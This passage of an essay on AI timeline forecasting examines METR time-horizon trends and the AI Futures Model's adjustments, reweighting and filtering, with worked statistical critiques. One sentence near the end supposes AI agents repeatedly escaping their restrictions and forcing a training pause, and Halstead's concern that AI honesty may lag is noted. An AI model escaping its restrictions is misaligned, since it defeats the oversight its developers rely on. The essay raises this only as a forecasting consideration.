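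Waiting for clearer evidence uses up time in which the pace may change again. Suppose that after a break the horizon really doubles 3.5 times a year, or every 3.4 months, and that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the models arrive at regular intervals and their errors are independent, the typical 95% interval for the new doubling time is:

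| Models since the break | Period | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 1.5 months to no growth at all |
| 6 | 1 year | 2.3 to 6.5 months |
| 12 | 2 years | 3.0 to 4.0 months |

After a year, the data would barely rule out the old doubling time of about seven months. METR gives the models the same tasks, so the errors are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

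A single new model is even weaker evidence. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours at the end of that year. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. None did, but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. That was only a few months behind the curve, which a coding error had made too steep.

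## The AI Futures Model: adjusting, mixing and reweighting simulated trajectories

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 simulations with the AI Futures Model, whose main input was METR's time horizon. Over the next year, the project shifted and widened the model's output, mixed three versions of it, and gave some trajectories more weight than others. The project published most of its reasons, so outsiders can work out what each adjustment does to a forecast.

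### Three stages of automation

The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December version, forecasters guess what time horizon an AC needs and how quickly the horizon grows with effective compute, which together determine how much effective compute an AC requires. For each trajectory, the model then simulates the company's computing power, workforce and algorithms until its effective compute reaches that level.

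In the second stage, AI takes over "research taste", which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself. On the way to superintelligence, it becomes a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

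The speed of the later stages depends heavily on a ratio, *b*, which describes how AI's speed-up of research would grow if only research taste were improving. It is the time the speed-up takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took, so progress accelerates by itself if *b* is below 1. With Lifland's median parameters, *b* is 1.2. But each trajectory draws its own parameters, and *b* is below 1 in 38% of trajectories and below 0.7 in 17%.

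As in Davidson's model, the draws are linked, so if AI improves quickly at coding in a trajectory, it probably improves quickly at research taste too. Among the trajectories that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below 0.7, twice the share in the whole ensemble. Early automation and fast takeoff therefore tend to occur together in the model, whether or not they would in reality.

Data determine only some of the parameters. The modelers guessed the rest and also had to choose the form of the curves. Kokotajlo's settings make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially and give an AC date of 2029. When he switched to plain exponential growth and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034.

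### Later medians and longer tails

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo adopted the December output as his own forecast:

| Forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, median for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, median for AC | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, median for superhuman AI researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland's two main reasons were that the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and that it assumes training data improves in step with algorithms, although a shortage of good data could slow AI progress.

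His new 90th percentile, 2085, reflects both a later median and a wider distribution. Measured from the start of 2026, his median moved from 4.9 to 6.5 years away, an increase of a third. Stretching the model's 36 years to the 90th percentile by the same proportion gives about 2074, so the other 11 years come from widening the distribution. Nothing that happens this decade can show whether 2074 or 2085 is the better figure.

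He moved TED-AI in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project, his January 2026 median for it was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His adjustments therefore shrank the gap between the two medians from roughly 5.5 years to 2.5. A single allowance for unknown errors, applied to whole trajectories, would have moved both dates in the same direction.

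Kokotajlo added a year to every date and put more probability in both tails. He gave about a 9% chance to drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to there still being no AGI in 2050. After watching five years of rapid progress, he found it hard to believe that an AC was more than five years away, but he trusted the model more than that intuition. He also wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, and he suspected that METR's trend would slow once reinforcement learning made up most of the training compute.

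He then mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, and said he expected his next revision to go that way. This is hard to square with calibration, which rules out predictable revisions. (Strictly, the rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. A median can drift predictably, since it should move later while nothing happens.)

A one-year allowance for structural error is also small, given that changing the shape of one curve moves the model's forecast by five years. Kokotajlo's wider tails cover some of that uncertainty, but he set their size by judgement, as Davidson did.

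### The April revision

In the next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both starting points are a few months earlier than the medians they had given in December. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

They had switched to METR's new task suite and added three new models to the data. This led them to shorten their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

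A plain exponential shows how much each change matters. At 2,000 working hours to a year, a three-year horizon is 13.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon. Reaching it takes 75 months at the old doubling time and 55 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the wait by another six months. Together, the changes move the date by 27 months, while Kokotajlo moved his median by a year and a half. The simulated growth speeds up on its own, so a faster trend brings the date forward by less.

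Not all of this reflected new events, because part of the faster trend came from METR's re-estimates of older models.

### Anchoring the model to uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. The project therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an AC requires. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

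A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If the present uplift is *u*, the uplift of an AC is *U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which give 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the date is sensitive to all three:

| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | AC arrives |
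|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | September 2028 |

The present uplift should be the easiest of these to measure, but estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a METR study that he and METR both considered biased downwards. At the high end, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April.

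The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually capable for its release date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt's views. Employees probably exaggerate their own uplift, but the authors argue that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate.

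That is true if employees exaggerate the *excess* by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, the excess grew 56-fold, and the raw doubling time is 1.2 months. The two surveys are also poorly matched, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

The authors fitted a curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and they estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth each year. They assumed growth of only five- to sevenfold a year because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. At that rate, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold, instead of 12.

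Each forecaster then gave every method a weight *w*ₖ and mixed the results:

$$P(\text{AC by }t)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(\text{AC by }t).$$

Uplift received the most weight, because its value at AC is easier to guess and its growth looks closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they track coding ability more directly than revenue does.

### Three methods that agree

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results. The agreement made him slightly more confident in the dates, and he saw the grades for *AI 2027* as further support.

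The three methods are not statistically independent. The same people chose the parameters for all of them, and all three run through the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff, which Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, called rough and out of date. The uplift and revenue estimates both rely on Anthropic's record and on an index of capabilities. The forecasters also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

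As with climate models, agreement can't reveal an error that the methods share. Write each method's date as

$$X_k=T+C+e_k,$$

where *T* is the true date, *C* is the shared error and *eₖ* is the error peculiar to method *k*. The difference between any two methods is *eⱼ* − *eₖ*, so *C* cancels. If the methods agree closely, the peculiar errors are probably small, but the shared error could be ten years.

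Mixing the methods doesn't by itself make the forecast more confident. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their means. If three distributions have the same mean and each has a standard deviation of two years, the mixture's standard deviation is also two years. Treating them as independent estimates would cut it to 1.15 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it should be 1.86 years, which is 7% narrower than one method alone. Kokotajlo's "slightly more confident" is about right if the correlation is high, as it probably is.

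An older forecast shows how mixing estimates can leave a shared error in place. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses at how much computation AGI would need, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the resulting date in the 2050s and judges it about 20 years too late. AGI has not arrived, so the 20 years come from comparing her forecast with more recent ones. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than such models assumed. Every one of Cotra's guesses depended on those two growth rates, so disagreement among the guesses could not have revealed the error.

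### Halstead's reweighting

Halstead thought the mixed forecast was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He worried about unknown problems, and that AI's honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck.

Changing those two numbers leaves open what happens to everything else in the simulation, such as the date of TED-AI. Halstead dealt with this by giving each trajectory a weight, so that the weighted trajectories match his distribution for AC. If a share *p* of trajectories falls in some range of dates and the forecaster wants *q*, each of them gets the weight *q*/*p*. With only three ranges, and treating "nearly 90%" as exactly 90%, the weights are:

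| AC arrives | Raw share | Halstead's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.857 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |

(Halstead used his whole distribution, so his actual weights also vary within these ranges.)

Unequal weights make the ensemble less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

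$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 trajectories, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 514 + 200 + 400 = 1,114, so the effective sample size is about 897. The weighting raises sampling error by less than 6%, which a few more runs would offset.

The main drawback of reweighting is that it preserves all the proportions within a range, whether they are right or wrong, because every trajectory in the range gets the same weight. Suppose takeoff lasts less than a year in 40% of the trajectories with an AC before 2030, 25% of those with one from 2030 to 2034, and 10% of the rest. Reweighting lowers the overall chance of a takeoff that fast from 34% to 31%, but leaves these three percentages unchanged.

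Reweighting lowered the forecast from 34% to 31% because the model links late automation with slow takeoff. Kokotajlo questioned this link in December, arguing that if an AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then and takeoff could be extremely fast. If the true figure in the last range is 50% instead of 10%, the correct overall chance under Halstead's dates is 39%, and reweighting moved the forecast further from it.

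This matters because Halstead expected delays from causes outside the model, such as unreliable AI, which could hold up the AC while computing power kept growing. In the model, an AC comes late when the sampled parameters make progress slow, so doubling the weight of the slow trajectories represents a different kind of delay from the one he expected. He could instead have added random delays to the AC dates and left each trajectory's takeoff unchanged. With delays chosen to match his 60% and 80%, the chance of a takeoff within a year would have stayed at 34%.

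### Caps and floors on takeoff

Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff from AC to TED-AI. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would make very long takeoffs less likely. For each trajectory he therefore drew a maximum length *M*, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also thought that real research has more steps than the model, so with a probability of 25% he imposed a minimum length *F* of six months. A simulated takeoff of length *T* becomes

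$$T'=\max\big(\min(T,M),\,F\big),$$

with *F* equal to zero in the other 75% of cases.

A 20-year takeoff therefore stays at 20 years or becomes ten, five or two, with a one-in-four chance of each. A two-month takeoff has a one-in-four chance of becoming six months. Across the ensemble, the rule cuts the chance of a takeoff longer than five years by half, the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters, and the chance of one shorter than six months by a quarter.

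Halstead thought automated chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", and halving their share may not be enough to match that view. If 40% of raw takeoffs were that long, 20% would remain. The caps also don't depend on the trajectory they are applied to. AI would presumably speed up chip production more where companies have more money and better AI, but the two-year limit is equally likely for a poor company and a rich one.

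Someone has to choose these numbers, and a stated rule is easier to criticise than a curve drawn by eye. Readers can replace 25% with 50% and see how the results change, but they can't check either figure against past takeoffs.

### Filtering for the speed-up at Anthropic

In an early 2026 discussion of the model on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said he was eager for real-world data on how much AI was already speeding up research, to compare with the model's predictions. METR's November report on Anthropic supplied an estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given that result a less than 4% chance.

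Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the trajectories that matched the speed-up and discarding the rest. This is reweighting with weights of 1 and 0. They set the result beside several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
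| Growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | 2027 |
| Growth in employees' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Once again the methods mostly agree, and once again they share much of their evidence, since several start from data about the same company.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the filter keeps fewer than 40 of every 1,000 trajectories, and any share computed from 40 trajectories has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. More runs would reduce this error, but the remaining trajectories would still come from the tails of the parameter distributions, which the authors set largely by intuition and had little reason to get exactly right.

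A result this surprising is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose someone gave the model's form an 80% chance of being roughly right, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, the chance that the form is right falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.04}{0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.2}\approx 44\%.$$

The filter assumes that the model's form is right and its parameters were unusual. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the form and the parameters but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

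Filtering also treats the 1.7 as exact, although METR's own range implies a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4. A forecaster who believes both the model and METR should settle on an estimate between the two. If the model's median speed-up for November was 1.25, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and METR's range is an 80% interval, combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4. The median of 1.25 is invented, but any model that gives 1.7 a low probability would pull the estimate down. Adding the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026 softened the filtered result by moving the predicted dates later, because the speed-up had then been growing less steeply.

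### What the revisions say about earlier spreads

The published medians since the start of 2026 are:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's August figure comes from his own summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The first two rows can't be compared directly with the last two, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an AC.

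Whether a revision is too large depends on how wide the earlier distribution was. In December, Lifland's 10th percentile for AC was 1.5 years away and his median was 6.5 years away. If his August distribution for the superhuman AI researcher had the same proportions and a median in mid-2030, its 10th percentile would have been in mid-2027. His new median would then fall at about the old 10th percentile, so the chance of arrival by that date would have risen from 10% to 50%. A calibrated forecaster's probability can rise from 10% to 50% at most 20% of the time, so this revision, though large, doesn't prove that his spread was too narrow.

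The change of model in December 2025 is stronger evidence. With Lifland's parameters, the new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old time horizon simulation's median date, compared with 50% in the old simulation. The authors attribute most of that change to better modelling and a smaller part to new data. If rewriting the equations can shift a forecast this much, sampling parameters within one set of equations gives too narrow a distribution. Widening the all-things-considered forecasts is the right response, but it doesn't show how wide they need to be.

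The direction of revisions can also reveal a fault. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Lifland's medians for AGI back to 2021. They went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025, rose to 2035 by November 2025, and fell again in 2026. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way one time in 16. This is weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly to news, and he didn't select any of those dates to test the idea. But a median should move gradually later as time passes without AGI, which makes five earlier dates in a row a little more surprising.

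The two forecasters have not converged either. Their AC medians were a little over two years apart in January and two years apart in April, although they used the same model and discussed the same evidence. In comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. In November both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they were reacting to the same report, so their forecasts do not independently confirm each other.

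### A revision is not an outcome

None of these changes shows that an earlier forecast was wrong, because no superhuman AI researcher has arrived yet. If one arrives in 2030, Lifland's August median will have been right, and the November revision will have made the forecast less accurate.

The 1.7-fold speed-up comes closer to being a real outcome, since it concerns the present and Kokotajlo had named the quantity in advance. It would give his August forecast a PIT value above 0.96. But METR's uncertainty carries over to the PIT value, and a speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising. The model's authors were not alone in expecting less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

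Others read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and criticised forecasters for needing METR to confirm what the AI companies had been saying for months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If that is right, the modellers have revised in the wrong direction.

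Forecasts with known outcomes allow firmer conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had expected too little progress, AI experts had come closer but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, made in March 2025 by extending existing trends, were also too low. However, these errors all come from the same 18 months.

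### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August, the authors have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't have to predict politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, supports that choice by citing Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo also argues that politics increasingly determines how AI will go. A forecast that leaves out politics may be better calibrated on this conditional question but tell readers less about when AI will actually arrive.

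The condition had already failed in a small way when it was adopted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Read literally, the condition fails whenever the leading company deliberately pauses, because AI is then not going as fast as it could. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a two-week pause probably doesn't violate. They have not said how long a pause must be to count.

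It is also not obvious which pauses are deliberate. A company that stops training because its agents keep escaping their restrictions is choosing to slow down, but it also has a technical problem. Halstead listed such alignment failures among the possible bottlenecks for an AC. The forecast should include the delay only if these failures are treated as part of the technical difficulty rather than as a reason for caution.

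Adjusting for pauses can change whether a forecast looks too early or too late. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Suppose one arrives in March 2029, after the leading companies have paused for eight months in total. By the calendar, his median was too early. Subtracting the full eight months gives July 2028, which would make his median too late. But companies would keep building data centres and studying algorithms during a pause. If they lost only four months of progress, the adjusted date is November 2028, very close to his median.

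Hausfather and colleagues handled a similar problem for climate projections by inserting the real emissions. An AI forecaster could insert the real computing power and staff if the authors preserve the model's August version and settings. The forecaster would still need a rule, written before the outcome is known, for how much research a pause prevents.

Simply discarding the cases where someone slowed down would bias the record. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that companies or governments intervene in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Among the cases without intervention, the fast share is

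$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9}\approx 31\%.$$

A forecaster who correctly said that progress would be fast half the time without any intervention would look far too aggressive. "How fast does AI progress when nobody intervenes?" has a different answer from "how fast would AI progress if we prevented people from intervening?", and the AI Futures Model is worded as the second question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional questions first on his list of open problems, now that AI systems match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

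The forecasts may themselves affect whether anyone intervenes. Lifland and colleagues used their November dates to argue for an urgent pause, and if companies or governments listen, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive later than the published median. An unconditional forecaster would have to allow for this. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% if nobody reads the forecast, and every 10 points of published probability prompts enough caution to lower it by 2 points. If *f* is the published figure, the actual chance is

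$$0.6-0.2f.$$

Publishing 60% would make the true chance 48%. Only a forecast of 50% would be correct once published. Publishing a forecast could also raise the chance, by persuading investors and rival companies that advanced AI is close. The true formula would then have a plus sign, and a published forecast of 60% would be too low.
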